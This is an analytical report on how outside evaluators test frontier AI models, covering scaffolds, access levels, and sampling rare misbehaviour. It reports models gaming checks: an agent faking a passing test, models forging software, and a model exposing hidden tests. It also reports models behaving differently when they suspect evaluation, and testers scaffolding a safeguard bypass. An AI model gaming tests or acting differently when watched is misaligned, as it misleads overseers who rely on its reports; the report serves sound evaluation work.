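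Models are poor at detecting their own failures by introspection. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five OpenAI models reproduce the results of published research, then asked each how confident it was that it had succeeded. The models succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence was also no better than random guessing at separating successes from failures, which is a worse problem for a scaffold that relies on it.

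Checks that run something seem to work better. In the logs that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, agents that explicitly verified their work, such as by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Agents that recovered from an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task, with the scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant. These are correlations, and tasks that are easy to test may also be easier to solve, so forcing every agent to run tests might raise success rates by less.

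An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks from the original grading software by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Some models without internet access forged a software component they couldn't download. The forgery passed in the agent's workspace but failed in a clean copy.

A scaffold that keeps retrying until the check passes gives a model more chances to find a shortcut that exploits the test. Such shortcuts can badly distort a measurement. OpenAI cites METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after METR's reviewers removed the successes that came from exploiting the test.

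### Many attempts and many agents

A scaffold can also run the whole task several times and choose the best result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

That figure depends on every task being equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that it solves a fifth of the tasks half the time and can never solve the rest. Its average success rate is still 10%, but 20 attempts at each task would raise the share solved to only about 20%, because repeated attempts help only on tasks the model can sometimes solve.

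A person or program also has to pick out the correct attempt. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. If p is 10%, then 10% of all attempts are right and 9% are wrong but accepted, so only about 53% of accepted answers are correct. A scaffold that submits the first accepted answer can't exceed that success rate, however many attempts it makes. Choosing the most common answer doesn't solve the problem either if the model tends to make the same mistake each time.

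Cyberattacks suit this approach because a successful break-in is easy to recognise. OpenAI's playbook reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute raised an agent's budget on a simulated network from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $5 and works 10% of the time, a success costs $50 on average, which would hardly deter a serious attacker.

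Teams of agents divide a task or take different roles in it. They can save time, but only on work that can be done in parallel. If 40% of a job has to happen in sequence, a team of any size can finish it at most 2.5 times as fast as a single agent. Agents that run on the same model may also share its blind spots, and a team can lose information each time one agent hands work to another.

Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in Codex on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, their benchmark for reproducing research. Without subagents, it solved 94.9% of the tasks. With up to one, three, six or nine subagents running at once, it solved 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4%, respectively. The best and worst results differ by two tasks, so there is no sign of a trend. But a single agent had already solved 37 of the 39 tasks, which left almost no room for improvement, so the test provides little evidence about jobs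 too large for one agent.

### The same model in different scaffolds

In February 2026, METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between models run in its general-purpose scaffolds and the same models run in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products. Many people had expected METR's scaffolds to understate what models could do, since the two companies had put so much work into theirs. METR measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe, then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each company's product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

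METR acknowledged that its versions of the two products were rough and that moderate improvements might be possible. It also saw preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which suggests that even general scaffolds suit some models better than others.

The CORE-Bench results show how far a mismatch can go. Nadgir and colleagues compared CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this kind of task, with the general coding agent OpenCode and with each developer's own product:

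| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Claude Code or Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Someone who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus 4.6 was almost twice as good as GPT-5.4, but the two perform about equally in their developers' scaffolds. Although reasoning settings differ between some of the cells, GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, so the setting doesn't explain its gap of about 44 points between them. More than half of the failures in CORE-Agent came from calculating the wrong quantity, while most in OpenCode came from timeouts and missing software.

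The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found a similar pattern on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was only 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, against 0.852 on an earlier version of CORE-Bench. The lower estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. The paper also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising the total, so agents with similar scores may have quite different abilities.

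The choice among good public scaffolds now seems to matter less for ordinary coding. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 of their tasks. One of the scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode and Pi add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models.

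Overall, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded. The choice of model explained only 2.7%, because all three models solved most of the tasks. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same success rate. A safety group with a fixed token budget could therefore solve about twice as many tasks with that model by choosing Pi.

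Specialised scaffolds had a clearer advantage with the models of 2025. Kapoor and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with their own general one on CORE-Bench and a small set of coding tasks. The specialised ones were more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, though they usually cost more.

Small tests can exaggerate all these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved 67% in its best scaffold and 40% in its worst, a difference of four tasks, about two of which could be due to chance variation between runs. But *Mingbird* (2026) cites a more careful comparison by Starace, who set out the analysis in advance and found that changing the scaffold shifted a single model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general research questions.

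A scaffold can also raise a score by leaking answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold distributed with a customer-service benchmark included examples from the test, and they discarded that scaffold's results.

### Gains measured in training compute

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to match the improvement from an enhancement such as a scaffold. If a model trained with compute C scores P(C) without the scaffold and S with it, the gain g satisfies P(gC) = S. A gain of 5 means that the scaffold helps as much as training with five times the compute.

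"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed tool use, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among solutions, and training on generated data. Most of these enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. The paper was an early argument that a model's abilities can be extended after its training ends, including by people without a large lab's budget.

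The figures are a poor guide to scaffolds in 2026. Davidson and colleagues took them from existing papers and ran no experiments. The gains came from different tasks and can't simply be multiplied together. Developers also now train models to reason step by step and use tools, which earlier systems often needed special prompts or software to do. The unit stops working near the top of a benchmark, because no plain model can be shown to match a perfect score until one achieves it.

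On ARC-AGI-3, switching to a better scaffold raised the score more than switching to a stronger model. In the standard scaffold, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol by about 15 points. The adapter raised Sol's score by 43 points, well above Astra's score in the standard scaffold. Nobody can convert this into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how much compute went into each model.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

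There is good evidence that scaffolds change what a model can do, at least for coding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of them, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that reflects the difference between the two models.

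High scores leave less room for differences, but this explains only part of the narrowing. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best removed about 30% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer models' failures. Complexity didn't help much either, as the very simple mini-swe-agent came within a point of OpenHands, a much fuller system. Upgrading the model while keeping another scaffold fixed raised the score by 24 points, more than the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for the older model.

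The results from CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 show that scaffolds can still greatly affect how strong models score. GPT-5.4 is far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it lost almost half its score in an unsuitable scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30 points when it couldn't keep its full working record. Most plausibly, strong models need less help deciding what to do next but still depend on software for memory, usable tools and enough computation. A basic scaffold that provides these may be enough for much research, but one that lacks them can make a very capable model look mediocre.

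Scaffolding can also help people misuse a model. OpenAI says testers at the AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards and used Codex to build a scaffold that applied this bypass to a series of malicious cyber requests. The scaffold kept the bypass in place across a long exchange, even after the safeguards had blocked a request. A test with only hand-written prompts would have understated how much harmful help an attacker could get.

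The comparisons above mostly involve scaffolds that anyone can obtain, so they can't show how much an outsider loses without a lab's private one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* provides the closest evidence. It reports that Grok 4 scores 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold from its developer, xAI, than in the public SWE-agent. Different teams built the two scaffolds with different budgets, and we can't tell from the scores which parts caused the gap. METR's results suggest that a good public scaffold can close such a gap, but METR tested the coding products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, which may differ from what the companies' own researchers use.

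## Should researchers get the labs' own scaffolds or build their own?

An evaluator who tests a dangerous model in a poor scaffold may conclude that the model is safe. Using the developer's scaffold makes that mistake less likely. But the strongest scaffolds are often private, and a researcher who borrows one relies on the company whose claims are being checked. The better choice depends mostly on what the researcher wants to show.

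### Scaffolds that fit one model

OpenAI and Anthropic have optimised Codex and Claude Code for their own model families, whereas METR hasn't tuned its general scaffolds for any particular family. Training can also accustom a model to one scaffold. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested open-weight models that other teams had fine-tuned on records of agents doing coding tasks. One model scored 49.7% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, the scaffold that had produced its training records, but only 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. Another fell to 8.4% in OpenCode, which couldn't parse most of the model's commands. The original models, before this fine-tuning, varied less between scaffolds, but one still fell from 29% to 8%, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

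*CoTrace* (2026) found a similar effect when a scaffold and a model developed together. One trained model solved 24.7% of a set of coding tasks in mini-swe-agent, but 35% in the scaffold that had evolved alongside it. In mini-swe-agent, the model often ended its run without submitting any code changes.

A scaffold tuned to one model may do little for another. *VERSE* (2026) took ten scaffolds that an automatic process had improved for one model and ran a different model in them. The average gain was close to zero. The main exception was a scaffold that gave the model a more reliable tool for editing files, fixed common errors in the environment, and reminded the model to edit the code and run the tests. But *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points. *VERSE* suggests that fixes carry over when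 they address errors most models make rather than one model's habits, which could explain both results.

If that is right, outsiders can build much of a good scaffold themselves, and they most need the lab's knowledge of its model's peculiarities. But the models in *DCAS* have only about 30 billion weights and are much weaker than a leading lab's internal models. METR found no significant drop in performance when it ran stronger models in its own scaffolds, so a mismatch is a risk to check for in each case.

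### Matching the scaffold to the claim

In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI advised evaluators to decide what they want to show before they choose a scaffold. It distinguished three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Suitable scaffold | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | Scaffold, tools, elicitation advice, budget, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair test of the claimed ability |
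| One model does better than another | One shared scaffold, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, token use and cost, and its known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack for that attacker | The behaviour and safeguards tested, the attack strategy, scaffold, and budget or effort |

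A result that supports one of these claims may not support the others. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as a good example of a controlled comparison, since METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of scaffolds for every model in a batch. When METR moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models. But a controlled comparison can still understate what a model can do, as ARC-AGI-3 did when it tested GPT-6 Astra with its standard scaffold.

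For claims about ability, OpenAI says evaluators should call a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out. In tests of safeguards, too large a budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it would be in practice. For every kind of claim, OpenAI also wants evaluators to check samples of the runs for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance.

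This is sensible advice, even though it comes from a company with an interest in how others test its models. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, and gives them specific advice on getting the best performance. METR received a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors" for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex is open source, so the guide covered software METR could already download. METR did not list receiving any private OpenAI scaffold.

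OpenAI's playbook does not settle how to test whether a model will misbehave of its own accord. That is a serious omission for unreleased models, because the 2026 incidents at OpenAI involved such behaviour. What an agent can do wrong depends on its permissions, how it is monitored and how long it runs, so to judge whether staff are using a model safely, an evaluator has to examine the scaffold those staff use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that outsiders can't properly assess these internal systems through an ordinary interface. They propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in the company's offices with access similar to that of its employees.

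### A system that outsiders can't reproduce

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how far internal agent systems can go beyond a single model in a loop. In September 2026, a system of coordinating agents proved that a smoothly moving fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents ran on an unreleased model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and gave the groups different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove.

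The staff also steered the work. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started.

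An outside team might be able to write similar software, since OpenAI describes no obviously exotic component. It would have more trouble getting the model, which was still in training and which OpenAI replaced with a newer version partway through. The team would also need a very large budget. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on the Navier–Stokes problem, averaging some 410,000 a second. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

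An evaluator's token budget is much smaller. METR runs about 1,000 attempts to measure one model's time horizon. If each attempt used the full 16 million tokens that METR allowed GPT-5, they would use 16 billion in total, about an eighth of the Navier–Stokes figure. For work on the Navier–Stokes scale, a right to use a lab's scaffold would be of little use without the money and rate limits to run thousands of agents at once.

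But an outside research group with access to the model may be able to afford smaller efforts. If the 100 agents that solved the earlier problem used tokens at roughly the same rate per agent, their output would have cost tens of thousands of dollars at public prices.

### Four ways to arrange access

A researcher can use the lab's scaffold under contract, run an independent scaffold on the lab's model, use a shared open scaffold, or have the lab run the researcher's tests. The ratings below are rough because nobody has compared all four on the same model.

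| Arrangement | Fidelity to what staff can do | Independence | Cost | Security risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab's scaffold under contract | High if it is the internal version | Moderate | Lab supervises, outsider learns the software | Trade secrets may leak |
| Outsider's scaffold | Uncertain, and may be too low | High | Mostly the outsider's | Outsider's test environment may be less secure |
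| Shared open scaffold | Moderate | High if no single lab controls it | Low, because users share the upkeep | Attackers can use it too |
| Lab runs the tests | Potentially the highest | Low | Mostly the lab's | Low for the lab, but the outsider's tests may leak |

A contract can cover anything from a few pages of advice to the full software. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a list of a model's available tools and scaffolds at the lowest of its three levels of disclosure, and the scaffold's inner design, including how it builds prompts and runs its loop, at the highest. The paper suggests letting evaluators see such material on servers that automatically cut off access on an agreed date. Embedded evaluators could instead use the scaffold on the company's own machines, without the company having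 to hand over a copy.

Building their own scaffold gives evaluators the most freedom but takes time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build one for a new model, and that outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR saves time by adapting existing scaffolds. Its staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix any spurious failures, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. In theory the runs take about a day, but with restarts and checks for cheating the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

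Some failures come from the lab's service rather than the scaffold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists very low rate limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and providers that switch without notice to a weaker version of a model when their servers are busy. An outsider who can't see the servers may blame the model for a low score that one of these problems caused.

Outside setups can also create risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during other organisations' cybersecurity tests, with some safeguards reduced. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute had switched on internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

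A shared open scaffold makes results easier to reproduce, and it suits small research groups that can't maintain their own. OpenAI proposes using Codex to compare coding agents from different companies, but this may favor OpenAI's models, since OpenAI designed Codex for them. A fixed set of scaffolds from several developers would be fairer, and it could include closed products. Thangarajah and colleagues made Claude Code work with other companies' models by intercepting the messages it sends to Anthropic's models and rerouting them, without changing Claude Code itself.

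If the lab runs the tests, the outsider supplies the tasks and scoring rules and the lab returns the results. This may be the only practical way to test something as large as the Navier–Stokes system. But the outsider has to trust that the lab followed the instructions and didn't pick the most flattering of several runs. The lab would also see the tests and might later train on them, even by accident. When METR tests open-weight models on other companies' servers, it accepts only hosts that can run them without keeping any data, because its tasks are private. Complete logs and an outside observer during the run would reduce the need for trust, though an observer who sees everything has nearly as much access as an embedded evaluator.

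The most convincing way to test a claim about the limits of a model's ability is to run the model with both the lab's scaffold and an independent one, then publish both scores. If the model does much better with the lab's scaffold, the independent test was too weak, and if it does better with the independent one, the lab may have underestimated the model. People who want to use an unreleased model for their own safety research need the lab's scaffold less. A good open scaffold and a larger budget would probably help them more, unless their work requires something like thousands of cooperating agents.

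### Blind spots and cheating

Companies build scaffolds for their own purposes, and an outsider who borrows one inherits its weaknesses. In one of METR's tests, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, repeatedly used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. An evaluator with no other scaffold might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. A lab that designs both the scaffold and the safety tests could miss such a problem for the same reason, so independent scaffolds are useful even if models score lower with them on average.

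METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. It did not report an experiment that changed only the wording, so the size of the effect is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in ReAct. In some submissions it included code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

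Even small changes in cheating could matter a great deal. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and considered neither figure a robust measurement. A lab's scaffold might include instructions that discourage cheating. Tests that use it would then show how the model behaves in that product but could miss what it does elsewhere. An outsider's prompts might just as easily provoke cheating that the lab's staff would rarely see. Evaluators who test conduct therefore need to try several prompt wordings and publish them, even if they have the lab's own scaffold.

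### Trade secrets and attackers

Labs have a commercial reason to keep scaffolds private. The law firm Venable, in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), counts a product's orchestration layer and workflow logic, which make up much of a scaffold, among the intellectual property a company should protect. Venable was responding to Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source code in March 2026, which Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). A packaging error exposed more than 500,000 lines. Evaluators played no part in that leak, but they could also spread secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that people who examine several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Embedded assessments could expose evaluators to more secrets, so Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervision, vetting, limits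 on what evaluators may take away, and cooling-off periods in their contracts. These measures answer most of the objection to sharing a scaffold with a few evaluators, but not the objection to publishing it.

Publishing strong scaffolds could also help criminals and hostile states. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They expect scaffolding to come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Their main example is an espionage group that used about as many hacking techniques as dozens of medium-risk users but received the maximum risk score because it had built a scaffold that let Claude Code carry out much of an attack by itself. This is a single case, and the general claim is still a forecast.

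But the group didn't need a lab's private scaffold, because it connected Claude Code to open-source tools for testing network security. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese state-linked attacker using two ready-made agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform. The attacker added a memory system to track possible ways in. Coding agents can also help write new scaffolds, as Codex did in the test attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards. Keeping a general scaffold secret therefore gives limited protection, which will probably shrink as models get better at programming.

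The case for publishing is strongest for general scaffolds that supply memory, file editing and a reliable action loop, because many researchers would benefit and attackers already have close substitutes. Publishing is riskier for scaffolds that break into networks, hide their activity and keep going after safeguards block them, since a better version could give less skilled attackers abilities they lack. Labs and evaluators can share those under contract and publish the test results without the code.

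## How deep must access go, and what does each level reveal?

A good scaffold shows outsiders what a model can do at its best, but not why it behaves as it does or whether it would behave the same way outside a test. To find that out, evaluators want to examine the model's internals and training records, which companies guard more closely than their products. How much access they need depends on the question. Proving that a model can write working malware takes little more than a way to send it prompts, while proving that a capable model will never turn against its developer may be impossible with any level of access.

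### Model access, information and time

People often use "access" loosely. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that separates what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

With black-box access, evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the internals, or lets them fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change all the internals. A company can also disclose information about its training data, how it deploys the model, its own test results and its safety measures.

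A company can be generous with one of these and stingy with another. If it worries most about trade secrets in its documents, it can allow deep access to the model and disclose little else. If it allows only a few days, hundreds of pages of documents won't help much, because nobody will have time to use them. The taxonomy's three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine all three dimensions, and each level includes everything in the one before:

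| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Prompting before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, switching filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' data, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Full view and control of internal states, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
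| Information | System prompt, list of tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the filters work and perform | Settings for tools and sampling, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, scaffold design, full test reports and transcripts, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
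| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, when the release depends on the result |

AL1 is more demanding than its label, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. It includes a helpful-only version of the model and the option to switch off the filters, neither of which ordinary customers get. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is clearly feasible for companies, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. They based the levels partly on existing practice, so the levels reflect what companies have been willing to give as well as what a particular test requires.

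### What each tool is for

Checkpoints help an evaluator find when a behaviour began. Suppose a finished model lies about its work and the company has saved 16 checkpoints, the last of which is the finished model. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, the evaluator can find the first dishonest checkpoint in four tests by starting in the middle and repeatedly testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. To learn why the lying began, the evaluator would also need to know what the company trained the model on just before that checkpoint.

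A helpful-only version of a model lets researchers tell whether the model refuses a task or cannot do it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) suggests that versions with reduced safeguards could also reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, because safety training may suppress such a tendency without removing it.

The raw chain of thought can show whether a model tried a task and failed, refused it, or underperformed on purpose. But training can make it less trustworthy. If the process that scores a model during training also has access to its reasoning and penalises suspicious passages, the model may learn to omit them while behaving exactly as before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for exposing chains of thought to the scoring process more than once. For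 Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid this. An evaluator who sees only the finished model's reasoning cannot easily tell whether it was exposed to scoring during training.

Token probabilities show how likely the model was to write something else. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A standard formula then gives a token with logit zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A customer usually sees only the token that the software picks.

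Fine-tuning lets evaluators test whether a model lacks an ability or just isn't showing it. If a model fails chemistry questions but answers new ones correctly after training on a few dozen examples, it probably already had the knowledge. Success after many thousands of examples is weaker evidence, because the training may have taught the model the subject. If evaluators can also customise the loss function, the formula that defines what training rewards, they can do more than make the model imitate examples. For instance, they could penalise every refusal directly.

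Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An evaluator might record them while the model makes true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe may then detect a lie in a new conversation even when the wording doesn't give it away. A probe can show that a model represents something internally. To test whether this affects what the model does, an evaluator can use steering, which adds the pattern the probe detects to the model's activations, or subtracts it from them, as the model runs.

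Gradients measure how much a small change in any input, activation or weight would change a chosen output. With gradients, an evaluator can estimate in a single calculation which of many thousands of possible changes to a prompt are most likely to break the safeguards, instead of having to try them one at a time. Gradients would be equally useful to an attacker, which is one reason companies are reluctant to provide them.

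### How many samples does a rare behaviour take?

The misbehaviour that Anthropic's monitoring caught in Mythos 5.1 made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, or one in 10,000. Suppose an outsider with black-box access wants to catch behaviour that rare. If each run shows it independently with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

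n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs takes about 300 runs to catch, and one that occurs in one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000. METR's time-horizon tests, with about 1,000 runs per model, would reliably catch only behaviours that occur in at least about 0.3% of those runs.

The same rule limits what an evaluator can conclude from finding no cases. After 30,000 runs without one, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 10,000. A company whose agents do a million tasks a day could still have up to 100 cases daily. Measuring the rate takes even more runs than detecting the behaviour once. The relative error is roughly 1/√(np), so an estimate accurate to about 20% needs about 25 observed cases, or 250,000 runs if the rate is one in 10,000. That many runs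 may be practical for one-line answers but not for agent tasks that last hours.

Token probabilities can sometimes replace nearly all of these samples. The probability of a whole output is the product of each token's probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the bad behaviour is one exact three-token command, and the tokens' probabilities are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0001, so a single calculation reveals a risk that would take 30,000 samples to detect reliably.

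Seeing a model's output probabilities also makes ordinary tests faster. If a model assigns a 70% probability to the right answer on a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 84 answers to estimate that probability with a standard error of five percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read it directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this access could partly make up for a short testing period.

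The shortcut works badly when the behaviour can take many forms, because nobody can add up the probabilities of, for example, every way an agent could sabotage an experiment. Models that reason before they act cause another problem, because the probability of an action depends on the reasoning before it. If every chain of reasoning leaves a small chance of the bad action, averaging that chance over a few dozen chains may be enough. But if only one chain in 10,000 leads to the action and the rest practically rule it out, the evaluator still has to sample about 30,000 chains.

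Importance sampling can help with some of these cases. The evaluator prompts or steers the model so that the behaviour becomes common, then samples from this altered model. To correct for the change, the evaluator weights each bad output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 10% of the altered model's outputs are bad, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original. The estimated rate is then 0.1 × 0.001, again one in 10,000, and a few hundred samples are enough for a rough estimate.

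The correction becomes unstable for long outputs because it multiplies a ratio for every token. If each ratio strays from 1 by about 10% in a random direction, the combined weight of a 1,000-token output typically varies by a factor of more than 20, and a few samples can dominate the result. The altered model must also be able to produce every form of the behaviour that the original could, or the estimate will be too low. Evaluators need the sampling settings as well as the probabilities, because the software that runs a product may discard very unlikely tokens, in which case an output with a small calculated probability never occurs.

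### Does deeper access find more?

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, perhaps a meaningless phrase, that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. The misbehaviour can be common when the trigger is present, even if the trigger itself is rare. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible triggers. Token probabilities are of little use to an evaluator who never tries the right prompt. According to Charnock and colleagues, Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that black-box methods were unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

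Charnock and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues as evidence that changing a model's activations or weights can expose dangerous abilities or misconduct that prompting misses. This is plausible because training a model to refuse a task, or to do it badly, may not erase the underlying skill. But much of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried such testing on a closed model.

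The more recent argument for deeper access concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research calls this evaluation awareness and says evaluators should now assume that it is always present and affects every black-box result. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.2%, a tenth of the real rate.

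Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview comes closest to comparing two depths of access on the same model. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 0.8% of the time. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into text, Anthropic found awareness that the model hadn't put into words 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research cites a later analysis of this kind that put unstated awareness at 16%. A researcher who read only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

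The exact rates deserve some caution because the detectors can be wrong. If a model recognised 1% of tests as tests, a probe that caught 90% of those cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 5.9% of all tests. Detecting awareness also doesn't show that the awareness changes behaviour.

Experiments that alter a model's reasoning or internal activity are better evidence that suspecting a test changes its behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages where the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

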